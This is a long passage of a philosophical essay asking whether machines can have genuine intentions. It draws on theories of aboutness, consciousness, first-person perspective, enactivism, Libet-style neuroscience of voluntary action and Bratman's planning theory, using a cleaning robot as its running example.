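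The other difficulty is that the people who rank the answers already have thoughts about the world. Wolfgang Stegemann objects, in a comment on the post, that humans write the text, set the targets and interpret the results, so all the meaning comes from outside. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* also holds that the problem remains unsolved. Dretske's argument about the soldered wire makes the objection more precise. If the people ranking answers all shared a false belief, training would favour states that reproduced it. The robot's battery provides a better test, because it charges at a dock and not at a window, whatever anyone believes.

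This objection therefore applies to some kinds of training more than others. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe networks that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game and develop states that track the position of the pieces, because the position determines which moves are legal. This training doesn't require anyone to approve the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention recent robots that learn from images, their own bodily states and records of movement together, so that training keeps some of their states because they help to bring about a result in the world. Attaching an already trained language model to a robot body would not have the same effect, because none of its states would have been kept because of anything the body did.

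Wojciech Kryszak, another commenter, points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until they work, and asks what the difference is. If an engineer does the tuning, Dretske can give the same answer as for the soldered wire. If the controller tunes itself by its results, he must accept that it has states about temperature or speed. That seems tolerable, since Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that having such states does not imply having a mind. They also suspect that what a trained network's states are about may not match any human concept. A robot that learned from its battery alone might have a single state for docks, wireless charging mats and the sunny patch where its solar panel works, and that state would not be mistaken in coming on at any of them.

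## Does a real intention need consciousness, a first-person view or a living body?

If a robot has learned only from its battery, there may be no fact about whether one of its states means "dock" or "anything that charges". People's thoughts seem more definite. A woman who means to plug in her phone is thinking of the charger by the bed, not of electricity in general. Some philosophers attribute this difference to consciousness, others to her ability to think of herself as "I" or to the fact that she is alive.

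### Experience and what it is about

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, what it is like to taste an apple or have a headache. Many philosophers used to treat it as separate from aboutness. They thought sensations have a feel but aren't about anything, whereas beliefs and desires are about things but have no feel of their own. Horgan and Tienson (2002) call this view separatism and reject both halves.

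Against the first half, Horgan and Tienson point out that when you see a red pen, the red appears as the colour of an object, on a table, in a room. Experience presents a scene that may or may not be there. They ask you to imagine a creature whose experience has always been exactly like yours, although it may be only a brain in a vat. When you see a picture hanging crooked, the creature seems to see one too, and its experience is accurate only if a crooked picture is in front of it. They conclude that experience by itself, whatever its causes, gives you and the creature a good deal of shared aboutness.

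They argue against the second half by claiming that thoughts have a feel too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can mean that going to see relatives can be boring or that relatives who come to stay can be. The words sound the same on both readings, but hearing them one way feels different from hearing them the other way. A cook may reach for a tool that is out of sight while talking about something else. Thinking that the tool is in that cabinet feels like something to her, even though no words for it go through her head. Wondering whether rabbits have tails also feels different from thinking that they do. If they are right, being settled on a trip may feel different from merely wanting to go.

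The phenomenal intentionality theory builds on these observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), its usual version holds that some states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other aboutness comes at least partly from those states.

Supporters argue that only this theory explains why our thoughts are definite. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so the same things cause thoughts about either. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth could not tell from the causes which we had in mind. Kripke's example about addition has the same form. Suppose "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has done nothing that fits "plus" better than "quus". Horgan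 and Tienson answer that thinking of rabbits feels different from thinking of undetached rabbit parts, and that the thinker can tell the difference.

Uriah Kriegel adds an argument that bears directly on intention, since people usually intend things that don't exist yet, such as a freshly painted fence. He notes that three attractive claims can't all be true:

1. We can represent things that don't exist.
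2. Nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist.
3. To represent a thing is to stand in a relation to it.

Kriegel gives up the third. On his view, thinking of Bigfoot means thinking in a certain manner, "Bigfoot-wise", and this manner is a way of experiencing. Causal theories start from relations to real things, so they need a further explanation of how a mental state can be about Bigfoot or the fence.

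### Is the experience of thinking rich enough?

The argument about rabbits depends on each thought having a distinct feel, and many philosophers can't find one. Robert Wilson tested this by thinking to himself that George Bush was President, which brought up images of a televised speech. After a break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. Other critics accept that the two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" feel different but attribute the difference to mental images. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that experience could determine content only if the two varied together in the right way, which nobody has established. Angela Mendelovici, who supports the theory in its strongest form, also thinks that the experience of thinking is too thin to contain everything we normally say our thoughts are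 about.

The argument may also prove more than its supporters want. If all the physical facts leave open whether I am thinking of rabbits, and my experience settles the matter, then my experience is something beyond the physical facts. Adam Pautz, who himself defends phenomenal intentionality, objects to the argument for this reason. Anyone who thinks consciousness is physical has to say either that some physical facts settle the matter or that our thoughts are less definite than they seem. An engineer could claim the same two options for the robot.

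### Intentions that nobody is thinking about

A woman who decides on Monday to paint her fence on Saturday still intends to do so on Wednesday night, while she is asleep. For most of the time that people hold an intention, they aren't thinking about it. Supporters of the theory that aboutness comes from experience therefore have to explain how she can intend something while asleep, and they disagree about the explanation.

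Mendelovici and Galen Strawson deny that an unconscious state, such as a sleeping woman's intention to paint a fence, is about anything. On their view, she is only disposed to have conscious thoughts about the fence later. Kriegel says that her state is about painting the fence if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and fully informed, would be disposed to say so. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that Kriegel traces the aboutness back to the interpreter's own conscious states. His condition, as stated, allows an ideal interpreter to say the same of an unconscious machine. The machine's intention would then have derived aboutness, as the sleeping woman's does.

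Searle's answer is stricter. He argues for what he calls the connection principle:

1. Every intentional state represents its object under some aspect, for example as Jones and not as the Mad Strangler.
2. No unconscious facts about the brain or behaviour determine the aspect. Only consciousness does.
3. An unconscious state therefore has an aspect only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states.
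4. So every intentional state is either conscious or the sort of state that could produce a conscious one.

Under Searle's principle, the sleeping woman's intention counts as mental because she can wake up and think about the fence, but no state of the cleaning robot counts, since nothing in it can ever become conscious. The principle also excludes many states that psychologists attribute to people, such as the unconscious rules that linguists think we use to understand sentences. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether anyone calls those states mental.

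Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that no version of Searle's principle is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. The principle conflicts with cognitive science only if it holds that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Against this, they point out that people with a word on the tip of their tongue guess its first letter and number of syllables much better than chance, so some unconscious state is already affecting their guesses. When the word comes to mind, the effects of that state change so much that it may no longer be the same state, much as a particular whisper could not have been a shout. Fodor and Lepore add that on some Freudian theories certain states must stay unconscious to have their effects, which would also be true of a man's secret intention to fail his exams.

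A weaker version of the principle, and the one that matters for a machine, holds only that a creature with no consciousness at all can't have intentional states. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible at first sight, and set it aside because psychologists don't dispute it, since the creatures they study are conscious at least some of the time. They object that Searle gives no reason why consciousness, rather than relative humidity or the time of day, should separate original from derived aboutness, except that he can't think of anything else that would.

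Fasching (2012) argues in *Intentionality and Presence* that to be conscious is for something to be present to someone, and that aboutness in the original sense is this presence. On his view, nothing is present to an unconscious computer, however well its states match its surroundings, so it can only behave as if it perceived or doubted. He accepts that this doesn't explain how consciousness comes to be about things, because he thinks no explanation is possible. His account fits seeing a glass on the table very well, but it fits a sleeping woman's intention badly, because no fence is present to her on Wednesday night either.

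Christopher Peacocke objects to Searle by pointing to unconscious beliefs. A man might say he isn't sexist, and have only fair-minded conscious thoughts on the subject, but treat women worse than men whenever he has to choose. We would normally conclude from his actions that he has sexist beliefs. We judge intentions the same way, as with the man who supposedly intends to leave his job but keeps committing himself to stay.

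Fodor and Lepore also argue that what makes a state a belief about rain, rather than a doubt or a wish, is at least partly its causal role, though they leave open what makes it about rain. By the same reasoning, a feeling of resolve that guided nothing would not be an intention, which weakens any purely experiential account of intention. When someone intends to paint a fence, experience may therefore be needed to make their state about the fence, but much of what makes it an intention is its causal role.

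To meet this proposal, an engineer would have to build a conscious machine, and there is no agreed way to do that. But the proposal doesn't rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consciousness might consist in functional roles or in causal links with the world. In that case, functionalists and supporters of phenomenal intentionality would both be right, and the engineer would need to learn which functional roles produce experience.

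### "I shall do it"

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thought that machines lack something more specific. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, took over an account of intention from Hector-Neri Castañeda, on which to intend to do A is to be disposed to think "I shall do A" and endorse the thought. The argument, which Berkich sets out in more detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something that can form intentions can act.
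2. Forming an intention requires thinking "I shall do A".
3. Thinking this requires a first-person perspective, in which one thinks of oneself as oneself and not under a name or description.
4. A machine only applies rules to the information it receives, and all of that information is in the third person.
5. No amount of third-person information about oneself compels the step to "I".
6. Therefore no machine can act.

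Oedipus illustrates the third step. He demands that the killer of Laius be found, but he would not say "Find me" because he doesn't know that he is the killer. He can keep learning facts about the killer for a long time without realising that they are facts about himself. Baker concluded from the argument that a machine cannot lie, because lying takes an intent to deceive, and that it cannot promise or assert, because these are intentional acts. She also concluded that a computer could never have "a will of its own".

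Suppose two cleaning robots, numbered 4 and 5, share a map and a timetable that includes the entry "Robot 4 docks at six". Robot 4 could store this entry, along with its serial number, its weight and a photograph of itself, and still not dock at six, because none of these facts starts its motors. Baker is right that adding more such facts wouldn't help. An engineer would instead connect the timetable to the motors, so that any entry marked 4 starts this robot's motors and no others. That connection isn't third-person information, so the fifth step of the argument doesn't rule it out. Baker could answer that the robot still doesn't think of itself as itself, and we would then need to know whether intending requires that.

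Berkich argues that it doesn't. Davidson's woman at the light switch must believe that by flipping it she will light the room. On a demanding reading, she thinks "By flipping this, *I* will light the room", which brings back Baker's requirement. On a weaker reading, she believes of someone, who is in fact herself, that this person will light the room by flipping the switch. A machine could meet the weaker condition with a representation of itself, and Berkich thinks it could have one without being conscious of itself. He adds that Baker's requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman fleeing a tiger just sees that a tree is the way out and climbs it, and he would lose the seconds he needed if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger".

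Oedipus again shows that the weaker reading is too weak on its own. He believes that a certain man's exile will end the plague, and he intends to bring that exile about. Oedipus is in fact that man, but he doesn't yet intend to go into exile himself. He lacks the connection that robot 4 needed between a representation of a certain person and the control of his own body. So Berkich's condition needs an addition, which an engineer can build into a machine. The system must represent what is in fact itself, and that representation must guide the system's movements in the way that only a representation of itself would.

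Berkich also objects to Baker's picture of a program. He compares it to a toy car that follows a route cut into the edge of a plastic disk, where whoever cuts the notches decides every turn. Many machines are not like this. If the car had an echo-locator and could notch its own disk when it met an obstacle, it would use information that nobody had given it in advance. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity did use such information. Mission control chose the destination, but the rovers built maps on the spot and compared possible routes by their slopes and obstacles. Berkich calls this intention of the crudest sort, and admits he has not shown that a machine can have the beliefs and desires Davidson's account requires. The rovers' maps alone also don't answer the fifth step of Baker's argument, because even facts about Mars that a machine collects for itself are in the third person.

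Baker later changed her position. In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, she distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective, which newborn babies and chimpanzees have, from a robust one, which is the ability to conceive of oneself as oneself. In a passage that Berkich quotes, Baker describes a dog who wants a bone she has buried, knows where it is, and goes there to dig. The dog has no concept of herself and doesn't need one, because everything she perceives and wants is already arranged around where she is. Baker allows that such an animal reasons about what to do and acts, in a minimal sense.

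This removes the main obstacle in the 1981 argument, because it allows an agent to have aims and act on them without thinking "I". Although it doesn't follow that a robot has even a rudimentary perspective, the robot's sensors do measure distances from where it stands, and its routes start there.

The robust perspective is harder to supply. Baker argues in *Human Persons as Social Entities* that it requires a language, and so a community of speakers. Berkich complains that she never explains how a child gets from one perspective to the other, which is what an engineer would want to know. The most developed proposal is the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's, which Baker calls by far the most comprehensive naturalistic theory of the first-person perspective she knows of. On his theory, a system has a sense of being a self when it contains a model of itself that it can't recognise as a model.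 Engineers can give a robot a model of its own body, but Metzinger's theory concerns how being a self feels, so to test it on a robot we would first have to know whether the robot felt anything.

Some intentions seem to need the robust perspective. A person can't resolve to become more patient, or to keep a promise because she made it, without a concept of herself. An intention to dig up a bone or to dock doesn't require that concept.

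### Having something at stake

Enactivists, a group of philosophers and biologists, think the difference that matters between Baker's dog and the cleaning robot is that the dog wants the bone because she gets hungry, and she would die if she never ate. The robot heads for its dock at 20 per cent charge because someone typed in that number. If it doesn't get there, it stops, and its owner can charge it next year without any harm done.

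Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, describes enactivism and adopts part of it. Enactivists hold that directedness belongs to whole organisms acting in their surroundings. Many also believe that life and mind share the same basic organisation, called autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces and maintains itself. Schlicht proposes that being directed at something is different from representing it. The whole animal is directed at its food, while representation, where there is any, belongs to mechanisms inside the animal. A simple creature could pursue things around it without representing them, but only a creature with the right kind of nervous system could be directed at something that doesn't exist. On this proposal, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a basic form of intentionality, but it could not intend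 something that doesn't exist yet, such as a painted fence.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument for the importance of life. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing the matter it is made of or it stops existing. Because its existence depends on what it does, things around it are good or bad for it whether or not anybody is there to judge. Jonas accused the early cyberneticists, who called target-seeking torpedoes purposeful, of confusing serving a purpose with having one.

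Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone explains too little. A cell either keeps itself going or it doesn't, so self-production can't explain how its situation could be getting worse. He added that an organism must register when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into two requirements for an artificial agent. It would have to produce and maintain its own identity as a system, and it would have to regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what keeps it in existence. The cleaning robot doesn't meet the first requirement, since its factory made it and its owner replaces its brushes, and it only crudely approximates the second.

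This proposal explains why anything should matter to a system, a question the other two leave open. It is less convincing as an account of what an intention is. Bacteria satisfy it, and few people would say that a bacterium intends anything. People also form intentions that work against their own survival, as a hunger striker does. Enactivists can reply that living gives a creature its first goals and that later ones grow out of these, so that even a hunger striker depends on having been a creature with needs. But that claim is about how goals begin, and it leaves open whether a machine could acquire them in another way. Schlicht has the related worry that enactivists wrongly equate the realm of cognition with the realm of biology, and he wants a theory of intentionality to leave room for artificial intelligence.

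Two recent arguments would narrow that room or close it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for his own view. Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our being living creatures, because a brain's most basic job is to regulate a body and because what a brain does, unlike what a computer does, can't be cleanly separated from what it is. If he is right, building a conscious machine might require building a living one, and the proposals about consciousness and life would become one. He presents this as a serious possibility, not a proof.

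The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues argued in 2024 that agency is not a form of computation. An algorithm needs a problem that someone has already defined, but nobody defines an organism's problems for it, so it must first work out which of countless features of its world are relevant to it. They trace this ability to the organism's need to maintain itself, and argue that no set of rules could capture it completely. The cleaning robot does lack this ability. But no animal picks out what is relevant perfectly, so a machine wouldn't have to either. To exclude machines, they must also claim that a system without a life to maintain can't find things relevant, which a critic of enactivism will not accept.

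### Attempts to build the condition

Di Paolo tried part of the idea in a computer simulation reported in 2000. His simulated robots moved towards lights. Their artificial nerve cells also had to keep their activity within certain limits, and when a cell went outside them, its connections began to change. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first moved away from the lights. After a long period of change, some of them approached the lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors during their simulated evolution. He measured recovery from a disruption. He chose the limits on the cells himself, and a robot that broke them would not have ceased to exist.

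In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed robots made of soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut or too much pressure would register throughout the machine as a threat to it. The robot would have to keep its own condition within safe limits while doing its other tasks. Man and Damasio suggested that such a machine might have something equivalent to feelings, and that its choices would then matter to it. The claim about feelings is a hypothesis, because they described a design and did not report tests of a finished robot. An engineer who built one might still not know whether it felt anything.

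In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported an experiment that used living cells instead. They grew human and mouse nerve cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the activity of cells in other areas moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Rallies became longer as a session went on, which did not happen in the same way in the control conditions.

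Kagan and colleagues said the cells showed sentience, by which they meant responding to sensory input through internal processes that adapt. Other scientists objected that the word suggests feelings, for which the experiment offered no evidence. Longer rallies are evidence of some kind of learning, but a few lines of ordinary code can also learn to play Pong.

The experiment is an odd fit for the enactive proposal, because the cells were alive but didn't need to play to survive. Each cell had to keep itself alive, as any cell does, but it depended on people in the laboratory for nutrients and warmth, which they supplied whether the paddle hit the ball or missed. For a rally to matter to the culture in Jonas's sense, the culture would have to lose food when the paddle missed the ball.

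## Where does a human intention begin?

To reproduce the inner origin of an intention, engineers would need to know what that origin is in people. Consciousness, a first-person view and a living body may all be conditions for having intentions, but they don't explain why a person who has all three forms a particular intention at one time and not another. Neuroscientists have looked for the explanation in the last seconds before a person acts. Most have studied very simple actions, such as flexing a wrist or pressing a key, which people perform whenever they choose.

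### Brain activity before the urge to move

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in scalp voltage that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people's awareness of wanting to move also begins that early.

The researchers studied six college students, but could use little of one student's data because her signals were so weak. The students watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full circle, they flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. A single trial was too noisy to show the readiness potential clearly, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time, aligned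 to the moment the forearm muscle became active.

When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and they reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before it, so the brain activity preceded the reported wish by about 350 milliseconds. In series where they had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

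They also checked how well the students could time an experience by asking them to report when they felt a faint pulse on the hand. On average, the reports were about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this puts the wanting at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap. More strangely, the students reported moving about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

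In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) argues that consciousness still has a part in voluntary action, because a person can veto a movement in the last 200 milliseconds before it happens.

Later experiments have confirmed the order of events. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of almost 40 such studies in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (2023). In the six published studies that allowed the comparison, brain activity began an average of 479 milliseconds before the reported intention.

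But Triggiani and colleagues doubt that these reports give the time of an intention. In one experiment they describe, people pressed a button that they couldn't feel click, and a beep marked each press. When the researchers secretly delayed the beep by up to 60 milliseconds, people gave a later time for their intention. In another, people who watched their own hand on video with a delay of 120 milliseconds gave a time 44 milliseconds later than usual. Nothing that happens after a movement can change when the person intended it, so people must partly work out the time afterwards.

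The students may also not have been timing an intention. The researchers described the experience to them as an urge, an intention or a decision, and most of the students chose "urge" or "wanting". A man on a diet can have a strong urge to take a biscuit while intending not to. In the laboratory nobody had a reason to resist the urge, so the difference was easy to miss.

### Recording and stimulating the brain directly

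Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 12 such patients as they did a version of Libet's task. The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of these, 760 were in the medial frontal lobe, the region where the two halves of the brain face each other, which includes the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements.

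In the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge, 128 of the 760 frontal units (17 per cent) changed their firing rate, compared with 20 of 259 (8 per cent) in the temporal lobe. Some fired faster and others slower, and more of them changed as the moment approached. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish this activity from activity a second or two earlier. Using activity from 256 units in the supplementary motor area, the program was right more than 80 per cent of the time at 700 milliseconds before the reported urge. They could also estimate when a patient would report the urge, typically to within a few hundred milliseconds.

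The researchers pooled the 256 units from different patients and analyzed them as if they came from one brain. Surgeons had placed the electrodes for medical reasons, so the first relevant activity may have occurred somewhere nobody was recording. Fried and colleagues leave open whether the activity they found causes the urge.

Stimulating the brain is a better way to test for causes. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues used electrical stimulation to produce an urge to move in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and movement without a felt intention in the premotor cortex, further forward. Fried and colleagues call the evidence striking. But the two effects do not always come from separate areas. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, stimulating the medial frontal cortex made people feel an urge to move a particular body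 part, and a stronger current at the same place made that part move.

A patient who feels an urge because of an electrode has not settled on doing anything, so the feeling is not enough for an intention. The movements without a felt intention are harder to interpret. They show that brain activity can move a limb when the patient feels no intention to move it, but a movement that a surgeon triggers may be no more voluntary than a knee jerk.

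### Random activity that crosses a threshold

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes that most of the readiness potential may be an effect of chance. Libet had assumed that it shows the brain preparing to move. In his task, people move without a cue, and the instructions discourage planning. Schurger and colleagues suggest that agreeing to the task raises activity in the motor system to just below the threshold for moving. The activity then drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses the threshold.

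In their model, the level of activity, *x*, changes in each short time step Δ*t* by

*Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.*

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the task requires a movement. The leak, *k*, pulls the activity, *x*, back down, more strongly the higher *x* gets. *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of its effect.

Schurger and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without the random part, *x* would rise to *I*/*k* = 0.22, where push and leak balance, and stay there, so the person would never move. The random part typically moves *x* about 0.1 above or below 0.22, which is enough to carry it over the threshold eventually.

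The slow build-up comes from the way researchers average their recordings. They select stretches of recording that end in a movement and line them up at the moment of movement. In the model, every such stretch ends with *x* at the threshold. Because *x* changes gradually, it was close to the threshold just before that, lower on average a second earlier, and near its usual level on average further back. The averaged curve therefore climbs smoothly towards the movement, even though nothing in any trial was steering *x* upwards. The average leaves out the many other rises that fell back before reaching the threshold, because no movement followed them.

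Weather records would show the same effect. Suppose someone finds the first day each July when a town's temperature passes 30 degrees, then averages the temperatures across years for each of the days before it. The average will climb as the hot day approaches, because hot days tend to follow warm ones, but this doesn't mean that the hot day was already certain when the climb began.

Schurger and colleagues fitted their model to how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the button press. They then tested a further prediction with 16 participants, though they had to leave three out of the main brain analysis. The participants did Libet's task again, but this time a click sometimes interrupted them at random, and they had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity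 drifts all the time, some clicks should arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond fastest to those.

The recordings fitted this prediction. Before the click, the voltage had drifted further in the direction of the readiness potential on trials with the fastest third of responses than on those with the slowest third. Participants couldn't predict the click, so they couldn't have been preparing for it. The researchers also left out the few trials in which participants said they had been about to move anyway.

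If the model is right, Libet mistook the start of an averaged curve for the start of a decision. A similar drift at another time might have led to no movement at all. Schurger and colleagues use "decision" only for the moment the threshold is crossed, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. That is close to when people report the urge, so on their account there is no half-second of unconscious deciding.

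This removes the main support for Libet's conclusion but doesn't prove it false. Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect random activity, and some of the early rise may still be preparation. The threshold crossing and the reported urge come at about the same time, but this is weak evidence because a delayed beep can shift the report.

The same doubt applies to the predictions from single neurons. Every trial that Fried and colleagues analysed ended with a key press, so a program could learn to tell late activity from early activity even if the neurons' firing rates were only drifting. To know whether the activity signals an intention, we also need to know how often it occurs when no movement follows.

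Engineers face this problem when they build brain–computer interfaces, which let people control a device through brain signals. A self-paced interface has to monitor the signals continuously and detect when the user means to act. According to Schurger and colleagues, the readiness potential has not proved very reliable for this, perhaps because activity often approaches the threshold and then falls back. An interface that moved a cursor every time that happened would move it when the user didn't mean to.

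### What to do, when, and whether

Schurger's model explains when a person moves, but not why she is ready to move. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. She puts it there because she wants coffee, and she will take a sip sooner or later, though chance may settle exactly when.

In 2008 Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard divided intentional action into three components: what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it. In Libet's task, people mainly choose when to move. The experimenter has already chosen the movement and expects one in every trial, although the veto Libet described would be a decision about whether to move.

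Some studies have also examined what people decide to do. Fried and colleagues asked three more patients to choose which hand to use as well as when to press. Some neurons in the supplementary motor area responded more strongly for one hand, while others responded alike for both, and the researchers could predict the choice of hand well above chance. So deciding what to do and deciding when to do it seem to involve some of the same brain areas. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which 26 people solved puzzles that took several moves. When they had to work out the moves themselves, they took longer over the first one, which suggests they were planning. Frontal and parietal areas were also more active, and these overlapped with areas identified in simpler experiments on volition.

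Deciding to act later also seems to differ from starting to act. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 people formed an intention to press a key, then waited about two and a half seconds before pressing it. A signal appeared before the reported intention, separate from the readiness potential and further forward on the scalp. It did not appear when people waited the same time after an outside cue. This signal is also an average, so it may not mark the exact moment anyone decided.

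People don't always know whether they decided to act. Simone Kühn and Brass had people press buttons in response to pictures. In some trials, a change of colour told them to choose whether to go ahead. Afterwards they said whether the change had come in time for them to choose. Some of the presses they said they had chosen were as fast as presses that involved no choice, which suggests that the change had come too late for them to stop.

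The cleaning robot has counterparts to the first two components. Its program selects docking, and the 20 per cent rule determines when to dock. But it has no counterpart to deciding whether to act, because nothing in the robot can reconsider the trip once the battery is low.

### Is an intention in the brain at all?

These experiments treat an intention, or at least a decision to act, as something that happens in the brain at a particular time. In *No Intentions in the Brain*, Kalis (2019) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that this is a mistake. She starts from Uithol and colleagues' review of research on the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area that neuroscientists associate with the control of action. If an intention to eat an apple is a state that guides the whole action, it should stay much the same whichever apple the person picks up and however they reach for it. But Uithol and colleagues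 found that activity in this area keeps changing with what the person perceives, and they could not identify a stable state that lasts throughout an action.

Uithol and colleagues conclude that the concept of intention is of little use to scientists who study the control of action. Kalis keeps the concept but denies that it refers to a brain state. She thinks the idea of an intention as a separate inner cause comes from functionalism and from causal theories such as Davidson's, and that everyday talk about intentions doesn't require it. Gilbert Ryle made a similar point earlier, noting that nobody reports performing a certain number of acts of will before lunch.

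Suppose we say that Charles intends to go to a party next week. According to Kalis, this is true if enough of a certain pattern is present. Charles makes preparations, keeps the evening free, looks forward to it, and has a sensible answer when someone asks if he has bought a present. No single part of the pattern is essential. If he keeps saying that he will go but never does anything about it, there may be no fact about whether he intends to.

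Such a pattern takes time. Wittgenstein asked whether someone could feel ardent love for one second, no matter what came before or after it. Kalis thinks intention is similar, so a recording of the last second before a movement could not by itself reveal one. Dennett also explains intentions by patterns, but he holds that the patterns are the intentions and can cause actions. Kalis denies both claims. In her view, Charles causes his actions, rather than an inner state called an intention.

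Kalis is right that what happens in the last second means little on its own. A wrist movement in Libet's laboratory makes sense only because the student has agreed to take part in an experiment. But her argument that intentions are not states is weaker. She cites the philosopher Richard Scheer's claim that we don't speak of intentions as lasting for a certain time, yet it is normal to say "I intended to go until I heard who else was coming." Charles will still keep the evening free after a night's sleep, so something in him must last through the night. It need not be one unchanging state in one part of the brain. A company's plan to open a new branch, for example, can survive for years in different documents and people's memories. Kalis also has to explain how a person can cause an action if none of the person's states does, and she admits that this kind of causation is as contested as the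 kind she rejects.

Block's look-up-table robot, which kept its promise to phone a friend, is a further difficulty because it showed the public part of the pattern. Kalis can point out that the robot didn't look forward to the call, but if no part of the pattern is essential, the lack of that feeling doesn't settle whether the robot intended to make it. To explain why the robot differs from Charles, she would probably have to mention how each produces the behaviour, which brings back the inner processes that neuroscientists study.

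### One starting point or several processes?

The evidence favours several interacting processes over a single starting point. People set a goal, choose a movement, time it, sometimes stop it, and become aware of some of this, and these steps can occur at different times. Sakata, Itoh and colleagues (2017) found in *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions* that activity began to rise in more than one part of the cortex several seconds before people moved. An intention may also play a part in an action without setting off the movement. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes a model in which intentions have particular roles at different stages of an action. Nobody has yet found a single event that starts everything, but researchers may still do so, since electrodes cover only small areas and averages hide what happens in each trial.

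The best candidate for a starting point is the threshold crossing in Schurger's model, which is easy to copy. An engineer could give the cleaning robot a steady push towards docking, a leak, a source of random numbers and a threshold. The robot would then set off at unpredictable moments. If we lined up recordings of its internal signal by departure time and averaged them, we would find a slow build-up before departure, like the readiness potential. But few people would say that the robot had gained a will of its own, because we had only added a random delay.

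Critics therefore can't reasonably require a machine's intentions to begin with a single inner event, because nobody has shown that people's intentions do. They can still require the machine to have the processes that people do have, connected in the right way. Its goals should influence when it acts and last while it does other things, and it should be able to call off an action when it has reason to. If it reports its intentions, the reports should depend on its goals and not only on observations of its own behavior, although people's reports seem to depend partly on what happens after they act. A machine could have some of these abilities without the others.

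A separate question is whether a machine's goal can be its own if its designers put it there. The students in Libet's laboratory also got their goal from someone else, the experimenter who asked them to flex their wrists.

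## What have engineers built under the names of intention and volition?

Engineers trying to give machines intentions have mostly worked from philosophy rather than brain recordings. They copied what an intention does over hours or days and paid little attention to the last second before a movement. Others have built machines that hesitate or develop interests of their own, and have called this volition. A machine may have a state that functions as an intention, or only a component named "intention". In either case, we can also ask where its goals came from.

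### Bratman's planning theory

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. A woman may want to spend Saturday at the seaside and also want to paint her fence. She can have both desires at once, however strong they are, and neither settles what she will do. Once she intends to paint, she has stopped asking, and the intention affects the rest of her week:

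- It gives her problems to solve, such as where to buy paint.
- It rules out conflicting options, so she turns down a lunch in another town.
- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't reopen the question whenever she thinks of the sea, though a storm warning might make her do so.

Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) add that people keep track of whether an intention is succeeding and tend to try again if the first attempt fails.

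Bratman thought we need intentions because we have little time and limited powers of reasoning. Someone who reconsidered every option each minute would get little done and could not rely on her own future behaviour. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the example of a person who intends to buy bread and so can already plan on a sandwich for tomorrow's lunch. Bratman's account describes intentions by their causes and effects, as a functional definition does, so engineers could try to build them.

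### Choice with commitment

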